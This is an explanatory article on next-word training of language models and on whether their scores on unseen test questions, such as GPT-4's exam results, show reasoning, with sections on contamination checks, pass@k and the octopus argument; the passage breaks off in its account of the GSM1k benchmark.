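# Language models on unseen test questions: what next-word training shows and what reinforcement learning on tests adds

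## How the models are trained and tested

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It can write by picking likely continuations one after another. The systems behind ChatGPT and similar products are language models with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by running the program over very large collections of text.

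In the first and longest stage of training, models learn only to predict the next word. Yet models with no other training can answer many questions that nobody prepared them for, in arithmetic, general knowledge, reading comprehension and other subjects. Many researchers take this as evidence of something like reasoning. Others suspect that the models have stored similar questions or trained on a lot of similar material. Developers now also add reinforcement learning on problems much like test questions, which may contribute to the high scores of recent products.

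### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in the sentence "Two plus three equals five" is one token, then during training the model receives "Two plus three equals" and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give 0.50 to "five", 0.20 to "six" and 0.05 to "four", and spread the rest over all the other tokens. The right answer, "five", is already in the text, so no person has to label anything.

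The loss for this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. The model gave "five" a probability of 0.50, so the loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. At 0.05 the loss would have been 3.00, and at 0.99 it would have been 0.01. To update the weights, the training program computes whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After the step, the model might give "five" a probability of 0.51 in the same context. In practice, the program averages the loss over many predictions before each step. OpenAI trained the largest version of its GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.2 million per step (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

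Every position in the sentence gets the same treatment. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x as a product over its tokens s₁ to sₙ:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Lowering this loss means raising the probability the model gives to text that people wrote.

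Next-word training does not specifically target question answering, but Radford and colleagues had reason to expect it to teach models some skill at tasks, because web pages contain incidental demonstrations of them. For example, one sentence in their training data begins "I hate the word 'perfume'" and goes on to give the French word, "parfum". A model that can translate will predict that word better than one that cannot. They also argued more formally that, because the loss on the answers in a text is part of the loss on the whole text, a model that predicted everything as well as possible would also answer as well as possible. Training may not get close to that point, and in their preliminary experiments models learned tasks much more slowly this way than with explicit supervision.

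### Setting a test for a base model

A base model has been trained to predict the next word but has not yet been trained on instructions, preferences or rewards. It only continues text. Given a bare exam question, it may answer it or may just as easily write a second question, since exam papers contain those too. GPT-2 had a similar problem with LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Most of its wrong answers were words that could sensibly continue the sentence but not end it.

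In few-shot prompting, the tester places a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by the new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. They called the test one-shot if it had a single example and zero-shot if it had only an instruction. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% with a set of fill-in-the-blank examples. It scored only 72.5% with one example, perhaps because the models needed several to pick up the format. The model may learn the task from the examples, or the examples may only indicate which of many tasks from its training is wanted. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave that question open.

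For multiple-choice questions, the tester computes the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most likely one as the model's answer, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Longer options tend to be less probable because they contain more tokens, so Brown and colleagues usually compared the likelihood per token. On a few datasets, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after the neutral prompt "Answer:" to correct for options that are common phrases in any context.

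*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for these tests, points out that such details can change scores considerably. Smaller base models need the format just described, in which the tester scores the text of each option separately. Larger ones can handle the format a student would see, with all the options listed under letters. A small model may therefore fail a lettered test partly because of its format.

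The tester can also get the model to write out steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much difference these steps make. In one example, the prompt includes a solved question about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt also explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model must then answer a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, it answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

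The largest GPT-3 model and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the prompt included eight worked examples. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they wrote no steps.

Wei and colleagues then tested two explanations for why the steps help. They had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, to see whether the extra tokens help simply by giving it more computation. They also had it write the steps after the answer, to see whether the steps only help it recall relevant knowledge. Neither variant did noticeably better than ordinary prompting, which suggests that the content of the steps contributes to the answer that follows. They also read 50 chains of thought that had led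 another Google model, LaMDA, to correct answers, and found the logic sound in all but two. The GPT-3 versions in this study were presumably InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further on instructions and human preferences, so they were not strictly base models.

### Held-out items and repeated attempts

A held-out item is a test question kept out of the training data. Machine learning relies on such items because a program that stored every training question with its answer would get all of those questions right but fail on new ones. Radford and colleagues describe the usual procedure as collecting examples of correct behaviour, training a system to imitate them, and testing it on further examples from the same source. They add that systems which pass this kind of test often fail when the inputs change slightly, so a good score shows only that the system can handle inputs like those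 it was trained on. Language models trained on much of the public web also risk contamination, meaning that the training text may contain the test questions or their answers.

One way to get unseen test questions is to write new ones. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems by hand because public code on GitHub already included solutions to many published problems. Their set, HumanEval, comes with automatic tests that run each program and check its output. They used it to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Developers can also hold back some test sets while they build a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models with fully public training data, reports that the team did not run its base models on four of its test sets until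 after release, so they could not have adjusted the training to suit those tests.

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two attempts at the same problem can differ. The share of problems a model solves in one attempt is called pass@1, and the share it solves at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

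Running exactly k attempts and counting gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of samples n for each problem (200 in their case), counted the correct ones c, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k samples that contain no correct answer at all. Suppose that 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to select three samples, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. For k = 1 the formula gives 0.2, the plain success rate. A tempting shortcut is to take that rate and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.49, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. The proper formula has conditions of its own, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells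 out: the samples must be independent draws for the same prompt, and n must be reasonably large compared with k.

A model can score very differently on pass@1 and pass@100. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which a single attempt by Codex succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the third, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A low pass@1 is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot produce an answer. A high pass@100 is of little practical use unless someone can tell which attempt is right. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, with higher temperatures making a model's attempts more varied. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

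### From GPT-2 to today's products

Before 2019, researchers usually trained a system on thousands of examples of a task and then tested it on that task. GPT-2 helped to change this. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford and colleagues tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a document, it scored 55 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with about 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, all of which had trained on CoQA's own set of more than 127,000 questions and answers. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts with no document to consult, it got 4.1% right. Its CoQA score did not always reflect much understanding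 either, because it often answered a "who" question with some name from the document.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on more than two dozen datasets. They added tasks unlikely to appear directly in the training text, such as unscrambling words or using a new word after a single definition. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, beating the best system that had trained on such questions and also had no documents to consult. It scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, compared with 36.6% for a system trained specially for that test, and it scored poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Testing next-word predictors on tasks outside their training soon became routine, and in 2023 OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on professional and school exams.

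By then, next-word training on general text was only part of how models were trained. Mid-training is a late stage of next-word training on selected data, often with many worked problems and question-and-answer text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) cites a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that an automatic check finds correct, such as a number that matches the answer key.

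Olmo 3 shows one complete sequence, because its developers published every stage. The table follows the 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning.

| Stage | Training material | Amount or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, with many maths, code and question-and-answer tasks | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, then merged |
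| Long-context extension | Long documents, plus mid-training data | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Model answers with long chains of thought | About 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Several days |
| RLVR | Problems with automatic checks, and some without | About 5 days, later 21 more |

The order of the training stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models including Apertus 1.5, which had reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and one version of Olmo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning.

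Today's leading products have all had these later kinds of training, so their exam scores don't measure what next-word prediction achieves by itself. The difference can be large. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 43.8% and the final reasoning model built on it scores 96.2%, although the test set-ups differed. Researchers need base models to study next-word prediction alone, and developers do not always release them. Alibaba, for example, has not released a base version of Qwen 3 32B.

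Recent base models also need a closer look than older ones. Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and chains of thought to Olmo 3's mid-training data to prepare the model for the later stages. The model still learned from this text by predicting the next token, but much of the text was meant to teach it to solve problems.

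## The argument from exam scores to reasoning

A high exam score can come from luck, stored answers or long practice on similar exams. People who take a language model's score as evidence of reasoning have to rule out these explanations. They seldom write out their full argument, but it is roughly as follows.

1. The model had not seen the questions. Its training data contained neither the questions nor close copies of them.
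2. Nobody trained the model for the test. It learned to predict text, and its developers gave it no practice on that type of question.
3. Guessing, recall and surface cues cannot produce the score. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that tends to go with the right answer, as when the longest option is usually correct.
4. The best remaining explanation is that the model learned general procedures. A general procedure works for every question of some kind, as column addition works for any two numbers.

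The conclusion is that the model has a reasoning-like ability and that next-word training produced it.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. It isn't proof, because someone may later think of an explanation that the premises leave out. The premises can also be only partly true, which weakens the conclusion without refuting it. A model may have seen 5% of an exam's questions, and most questions require both recall and some working out. A law student, for example, must remember a rule and then apply it to the case.

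The conclusion is fairly modest and leaves open whether the model has any conscious experience. The model could work differently from a person, as a pocket calculator does. It could also make frequent mistakes, because it might apply a general procedure unreliably, or have one for arithmetic and none for geometry.

Different research bears on each premise:

| Premise | Rival explanation of the score | Research that tests it |
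|---|---|---|
| The questions were unseen | The model stored the answers | Searches for leaked questions; tests written after training |
| Nobody trained the model for the test | The model practised that type of question | Experiments that vary the amount of test-like training material |
| Guessing, recall and cues are not enough | Familiar facts and wording carried the model through | Tests that change the numbers or wording of known questions |
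| The model learned general procedures | Many narrow habits happen to cover the exam | Studies of how models reach their answers |

Experiments with reinforcement learning bear on the claim that next-word training produced the ability, since later training may have supplied much of it.

### GPT-4's exam results

The best-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which gives GPT-4's results on about thirty exams written for people, from school tests to professional qualifications. The report states that OpenAI "did no specific training for these exams".

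OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent past papers and on practice exams that it bought. For most multiple-choice exams, it used one paper to adjust its procedure and ran a second only once, for the final score. The prompt contained solved questions from a similar exam, with explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. Paid graders with relevant experience marked the formal essays.

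The table shows some of the results, alongside those of the previous model, GPT-3.5. The bar exam qualifies lawyers in many US states, and the LSAT is a test for admission to law school. AP exams cover university-level courses taught in high schools, with grades from 1 to 5. AMC 10 and AMC 12 are school mathematics competitions, and Codeforces hosts programming contests. The table gives percentiles as ranges where many candidates share a grade. The last column gives the share of questions that OpenAI found in the training data.

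| Exam | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 percentile | Questions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | about 90th | about 10th | 0% |
| LSAT | 163 | about 88th | about 40th | 39% |
| AP Biology | 5 | 85th–100th | 62nd–85th | 1% |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 | 43rd–59th | 0–7th | 3% |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd | 92% |
| AMC 12 | 60 / 150 | 45th–66th | 4th–8th | 4% |
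| AMC 10 | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th | 4% |
| Codeforces | rating 392 | below 5th | below 5th | 0% |

Guessing cannot explain GPT-4's better results. On the LSAT, it got 76 of 100 questions right. Each question had five options, so a guesser would expect 20 right answers, give or take about 4. On AMC 10, however, GPT-4 got 5 of 25 five-option questions right, the same as a guesser would expect. OpenAI also tested it on ten recent programming contests from Codeforces, with ten attempts at each problem, and it solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests. On Leetcode, a site for programming practice, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

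GPT-4 scored high on many exams that reward wide knowledge but did worse on hard programming and competition problems, which need a longer chain of working. This pattern suggests that recall explains much of its performance. There are exceptions, since GPT-4 also did well on the LSAT, which mostly tests reading and argument, and reached about the 89th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university admission test. One could reply that GPT-4 had learned general procedures for some kinds of problem and not for others. That is reasonable, but it is a narrower conclusion than "GPT-4 can reason".

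One of GPT-4's wrong answers looks like the effect of a surface cue. OpenAI published a multiple-choice question asking for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose "Presley". The right answer is Perkins, because Presley's father was not an actor. The far more common name apparently outweighed the detail about the father. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 sometimes makes simple reasoning errors that seem inconsistent with its competence in so many fields.

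*ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports an independent test in which GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on a university computer science exam, about as many as the average student and 3.5 more than GPT-3.5. The paper also notes that outsiders cannot easily replicate OpenAI's results because the exam sets the company used are not available.

### What GPT-4 had seen in training

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pretraining data for exam questions after removing all spaces and symbols from both the exams and the training text. It searched for three random 50-character strings from each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared. It then calculated scores with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower one.

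On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 64% of the contaminated questions correctly and 84% of the others. Leaked answers should have produced the opposite result. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it answered 76% of the contaminated questions correctly and 60% of the others, but only ten questions were uncontaminated. Across all the exams, the difference was usually small and favored each group about equally often. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results.

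OpenAI acknowledged that the search could miss slightly reworded questions and that it ignored the answers, so a match doesn't show that the answer was in the training data. All three essay questions from the 2022 AP English Literature exam counted as contaminated, although most of GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021. The matches may come from standard instructions or quoted passages. OpenAI did not search the data it used for RLHF, which it considered too small to contain many exam questions.

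The dates are probably better evidence than the search that GPT-4 had not seen the 2022 papers, although its training data included a small amount of later text. The dates don't rule out that it had seen older questions that closely resemble the new ones. Later studies of leaked benchmarks have looked for such near-copies more thoroughly.

The premise that nobody trained the model for the test is harder to defend. OpenAI included problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's pretraining data to improve the model's mathematics. It described GPT-4's score of 92.0% on GSM8K as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning". Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results.

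These were benchmarks, not the exams in the table, and the mathematics problems made up a tiny fraction of the training text. GPT-4 still scored no better than chance on AMC 10, even though MATH consists of competition problems. But "no specific training for these exams" doesn't rule out practice on similar problems. OpenAI published no details of how it assembled the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this practice GPT-4 had. Experiments with test-task training approach the question by controlling how much practice a model gets.

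### How much came from next-word training

GPT-4's headline exam scores come from the version trained with RLHF. To measure RLHF's contribution, OpenAI also tested the base model on the multiple-choice sections. The base model averaged 73.7% across 28 exams and exam sections, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams changed more than the averages, in both directions. After RLHF, the score rose from 58.3% to 71.7% on AP Chemistry and fell from 90.0% to 76.7% on AP Microeconomics. Some of this change may be noise because the tests are short. The Microeconomics test had 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four questions.

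The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions and leaves out the bar exam, Codeforces and Leetcode. OpenAI explained that comparing written answers would be unfair, because its way of prompting for them probably favours a model that follows instructions. The figures therefore don't show how the base model would have done on the bar exam essays.

There is some evidence that the base model could do more than answer multiple-choice questions. With few-shot prompts, it scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It also wrote working code for 67.0% of the HumanEval problems. OpenAI's search flagged 25% of HumanEval as contaminated, and the model solved 65.6% of the rest.

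The base-model comparison is good evidence that RLHF added little to GPT-4's multiple-choice scores. It is weaker evidence that predicting ordinary text was enough to produce them, because the base model's training data included the mathematics problems and perhaps other exam-like material. The comparison also does not show what RLVR adds, since OpenAI did not mention RLVR in connection with GPT-4.

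### The dispute over the bar exam

The bar exam result attracted the most attention. In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Stanford Law School describes how its legal technology centre, CodeX, and the company Casetext gave GPT-4 the test and announced "a watershed moment". Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

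Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted these scores for the sake of argument and asked whether they put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile. OpenAI had cited no source for that figure, but Martínez found that it matches a chart for a February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. On the latest July chart he could find, the same score is at about the 68th percentile.

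He then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time test takers. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, based on official data, and calculated the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His percentile table implies a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, near the 62nd percentile. The same method puts GPT-4 at the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the written half. Compared only with candidates who passed, GPT-4 was at about the 45th percentile overall (the paper's abstract gives the 48th) and the 15th on the written half.

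Martínez also checked the scores by running the multiple-choice test 50 times with slightly varied settings. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost the same as the 75.7% in the original study. It scored 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer each question and 79.5% when he gave it solved examples with explanations.

Martínez had more doubts about the written half. The original graders were lawyers but reported no training in marking the bar exam, and they compared GPT-4's answers with samples of good answers instead of using the official marking guidelines. Even so, he accepted that these marks would have to be wildly wrong to overturn the pass, since GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270. The original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

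The percentile depends on who else sat the exam, so it matters less to the argument about reasoning than it did to the headlines. The multiple-choice result holds up, with about 151 right answers when guessing would get 50 on average. A more serious problem for the argument is that people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 effectively has the book open, as Martínez points out, because its weights retain much of its training text. A candidate who can look up every rule needs less skill in applying them to reach the same score. The bar exam result is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 was not just guessing, but much weaker evidence that it was not relying on recall.

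### The argument from the training objective

Some researchers reach a similar conclusion without relying on exams, arguing that a model can predict text well only if it captures something of what produced the text. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* transcribes an example that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Sutskever imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the murderer. To predict the name, Sutskever argued, a model has to work out who did it from the clues and the characters' motives, which takes "a fair amount of reasoning".

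In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said more generally that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. He also argued that a system trained to imitate people could do better than they do. A good enough model, asked what a person of great insight would do, might work out the answer from what it has learned about ordinary people, even if nobody that insightful exists.

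The example, like Radford and colleagues' argument about GPT-2, holds for a perfect predictor, which training may never produce. Suppose that a novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects, and that the murderer's name is a single token. A model that can't distinguish between the suspects gives the name a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08. A model that can identify the murderer might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If the average loss is 2 per token, this improvement lowers the loss on the whole book by about a thousandth of one percent. Predicting the author's style slightly better could lower it much more.

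Sutskever's side can answer that keeping track of what each character knows and wants helps to predict many sentences in many books, so training rewards that skill on far more than the last page. But a model can also get the murderer's name right without tracking the characters. It may have read a review that gives away the ending, or have learned that the murderer is usually not the obvious suspect. A correct prediction of the name therefore needs the same checks as a correct exam answer.

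A wrong prediction is also hard to interpret. Underwood (2024) points out that a model that fails to predict Jane Austen's next sentence may just be bad at her style. He proposes a test that goes through a novel about 900 words at a time. The model gets a recap and a new passage, summarises the passage and predicts what will happen next. Underwood then compares the prediction with the model's summary of the next passage. This measures how well the model anticipates the plot, regardless of how well it can imitate the prose.

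Critics sometimes argue the opposite, that a program trained only to predict words cannot be reasoning. *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* quotes a reply from an online commenter, Nabeel Q, who compared training with evolution. Natural selection is a fairly simple process that produced people, but knowing that people evolved doesn't explain how their minds work. Likewise, knowing how developers train a model doesn't explain how it arrives at an answer. The comparison is a good reply to the critics, but it also limits what Sutskever's example can show. A model could reach low prediction loss by many different methods, and researchers have to find out by experiment which ones it uses.

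Sutskever later said that current models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*). This is consistent with his earlier argument, which was about what good prediction would require, but it means that the argument cannot replace tests on actual models.

### The objection that form is not meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that no amount of next-word training can teach a system what language means. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey. Intents usually concern things outside language. A system trained only to predict text is given the form but never the intents, so in their view it cannot learn the relation between the two.

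They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but it has never seen the islands or anything on them. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one speaker. It can manage small talk, but then the other speaker, under attack from a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot work out useful advice.

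According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, the argument grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. It has continued since, partly because the two sides often use "meaning" and "understanding" in different senses.

A defender of the argument from exam scores can accept Bender and Koller's definition and reply that many exam questions don't require meaning in this sense. Anyone who follows the rules of column addition gets the right sum, whether or not they connect the digits with real quantities. If next-word training can teach a model such rules, it can give the model a general procedure, which is all the exam argument claims. On this view, the objection limits what counts as understanding but leaves the claim about reasoning-like ability largely intact.

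Another reply is that the octopus had only the conversations of two people to learn from, while a model trained on the web gets descriptions of bears, instructions for making things out of sticks, sums with their answers, and programs printed beside their output. This text records how bears, sticks and weapons relate to one another, which may be enough for the model to give useful advice without any contact with a bear. Supporters of the objection can answer that relations between words are still only form, however many there are. That is true by their definition, but if form can be enough for useful advice, the octopus's ignorance of real sticks doesn't show that it must give bad advice.

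GPT-4's exam scores don't settle the matter. The objection applies to systems trained only to predict strings, and the version of GPT-4 that took the exams had also learned from people's judgements of its answers, which depend partly on what the raters took the words to mean. The base model is a fairer test, and it did about as well on multiple-choice questions. If the base model can't learn meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, then either those questions don't require it or the model found the answers through recall and surface cues. The octopus story fits the second explanation better, because the octopus copes with familiar exchanges but fails on a new problem. Researchers can test for recall and surface cues by changing questions a model answers correctly so that the familiar wording no longer leads to the right answer.

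## What makes a question unseen

The argument from exam scores begins with the premise that the model had not seen the questions. A question can be unseen in a weak sense, where the training text lacks its exact words but includes a reworded copy, or in a strong sense, where the training text contains nothing that works the same way. A right answer is much better evidence of a general procedure if the question was unseen in the strong sense.

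### Degrees of novelty

Suppose the training text contains the problem "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" and its answer, 18. Test questions can vary in how closely they resemble this problem.

| Degree of novelty | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? | 18 |
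| Paraphrase | A bakery had 4 trays holding a dozen rolls apiece. Customers have bought 30. How many remain? | 18 |
| Translation | Un boulanger remplit 4 plaques de 12 petits pains et en vend 30. Combien en reste-t-il ? | 18 |
| Same template, new numbers | A baker fills 7 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 48 rolls. How many are left? | 57 |
| Same type | A school hires 3 buses with 40 seats each for 95 pupils. How many seats stay empty? | 25 |
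| New type | One baker fills a tray in 10 minutes and another in 15. How long do they need to fill one tray together? | 6 minutes |

A model that has stored the original can answer the exact copy just by continuing the text. To answer the paraphrase or the translation, it must connect different words with the stored problem, but the answer is still 18. With new numbers, the answer changes and the model has to calculate it, although the familiar wording still indicates which operations to use and in what order. The bus question lacks that wording, so the model must recognise that seats and pupils correspond to rolls made and rolls sold. The last question requires adding two rates, 1/10 and 1/15 of a tray per minute, to get 1/6, instead of multiplying and then subtracting.

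These degrees have no sharp boundaries. If "arithmetic word problem" counts as a type, even the last question is the same type as the first. Novelty also depends as much on the training text as on the question. The question about two bakers is new to a model whose training text includes only the one about trays, but school textbooks contain many problems about people working together, and a model trained on the web has probably been trained on many of them. Nobody can tell how new a question is to a model without knowing something about its training data, which most companies keep secret.

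### Looking for leaked questions

Most developers check for leaks by searching for shared strings. They take every run of n consecutive tokens in the test, called an n-gram, and remove training documents that contain the same run. Brown and colleagues used runs of 13 for GPT-3, and OpenAI's search for GPT-4 used strings of 50 characters. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trains models to complete code in the programming language Pharo, removed all training code that shared an 8-gram with the reference solutions to its tests.

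String searches take little compute and find exact copies, but they miss copies that have been even lightly reworded. The paraphrase of the baker problem shares no run of more than two words with the original, and the version with new numbers shares at most five, so an 8-gram search would miss both. Searching for shorter runs would catch more copies, but it would also flag thousands of unrelated problems that end in "How many are left?"

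Researchers use near-duplicate retrieval to find reworded copies. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. For each test question, they retrieve the training texts with the highest similarity.

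A high similarity score often reflects a shared topic. Two problems about bakers may score as close even if they need different arithmetic, while the bus problem may score as further from a baker problem that needs the same arithmetic. A person or another model must therefore check the matches. Retrieval also takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of the pretraining data they were studying. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a faster tool that searches very large collections for passages with nearly the same wording. The paper lists 36 test questions that this search flagged and an exact search did not. They include a question about direct and alternating current that was manually labelled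 as semantic contamination, meaning that the training text had the same content in other words.

Researchers can also look for leaks without the training data, by measuring the probability that the model gives to the test text. A model tends to give higher probability to text it has trained on. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a question and divided by the number of characters c:

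(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by the number of characters makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. A plainly worded question can get a high probability even if the model has never seen it, so some researchers check whether the model gives the original wording a higher probability than reworded versions. This check doesn't help if the model trained on a paraphrase. Later training can also change a model's probabilities a great deal without changing what text it has seen.

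### How much leakage could explain a score

A few leaked questions don't make a score worthless. Let S be the measured score, q the share of questions that leaked, and T the score on the rest. If the model answers every leaked question correctly, then

S = q + (1 − q) × T

which rearranges to

T = (S − q) / (1 − q)

If the measured score is 80% and a fifth of the questions leaked, T is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The leak added only five points, because the model would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Leakage and guessing alone could produce a score of 80% only if many more questions had leaked. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives T = 25%, so the formula gives q = 0.55/0.75, or about 73%. If the test requires a written number that nobody could guess, q has to be 80%.

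The formula assumes that the model always answers leaked questions correctly, which exaggerates the effect of a leak. GPT-4, for instance, got many of the leaked LSAT questions wrong. If the model answers only 90% of the leaked questions correctly, T in the first example rises from 75% to 77.5%. The formula also assumes that the leaked questions are no easier than the others and that training on them doesn't help with the others. Recent experiments cast doubt on this last assumption.

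### A fresh copy of an old test

The best way to measure the effect of leaks is to write a new test that matches the old one and give models both. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, by writing GSM1k, a test of 1,205 new problems.

Human annotators wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote new ones with the same number. In one new problem, a man buys six shares at $40 each, and the task is to find the selling price that would make him $24. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the new answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further quality audit. The researchers then dropped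 another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models do worse with larger numbers.

The researchers checked in three ways that GSM1k matched GSM8K. First, they showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for spotting the odd one out. The participants succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier. Third, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which the researchers judged had not been trained on GSM8K data, did about equally well on both sets.

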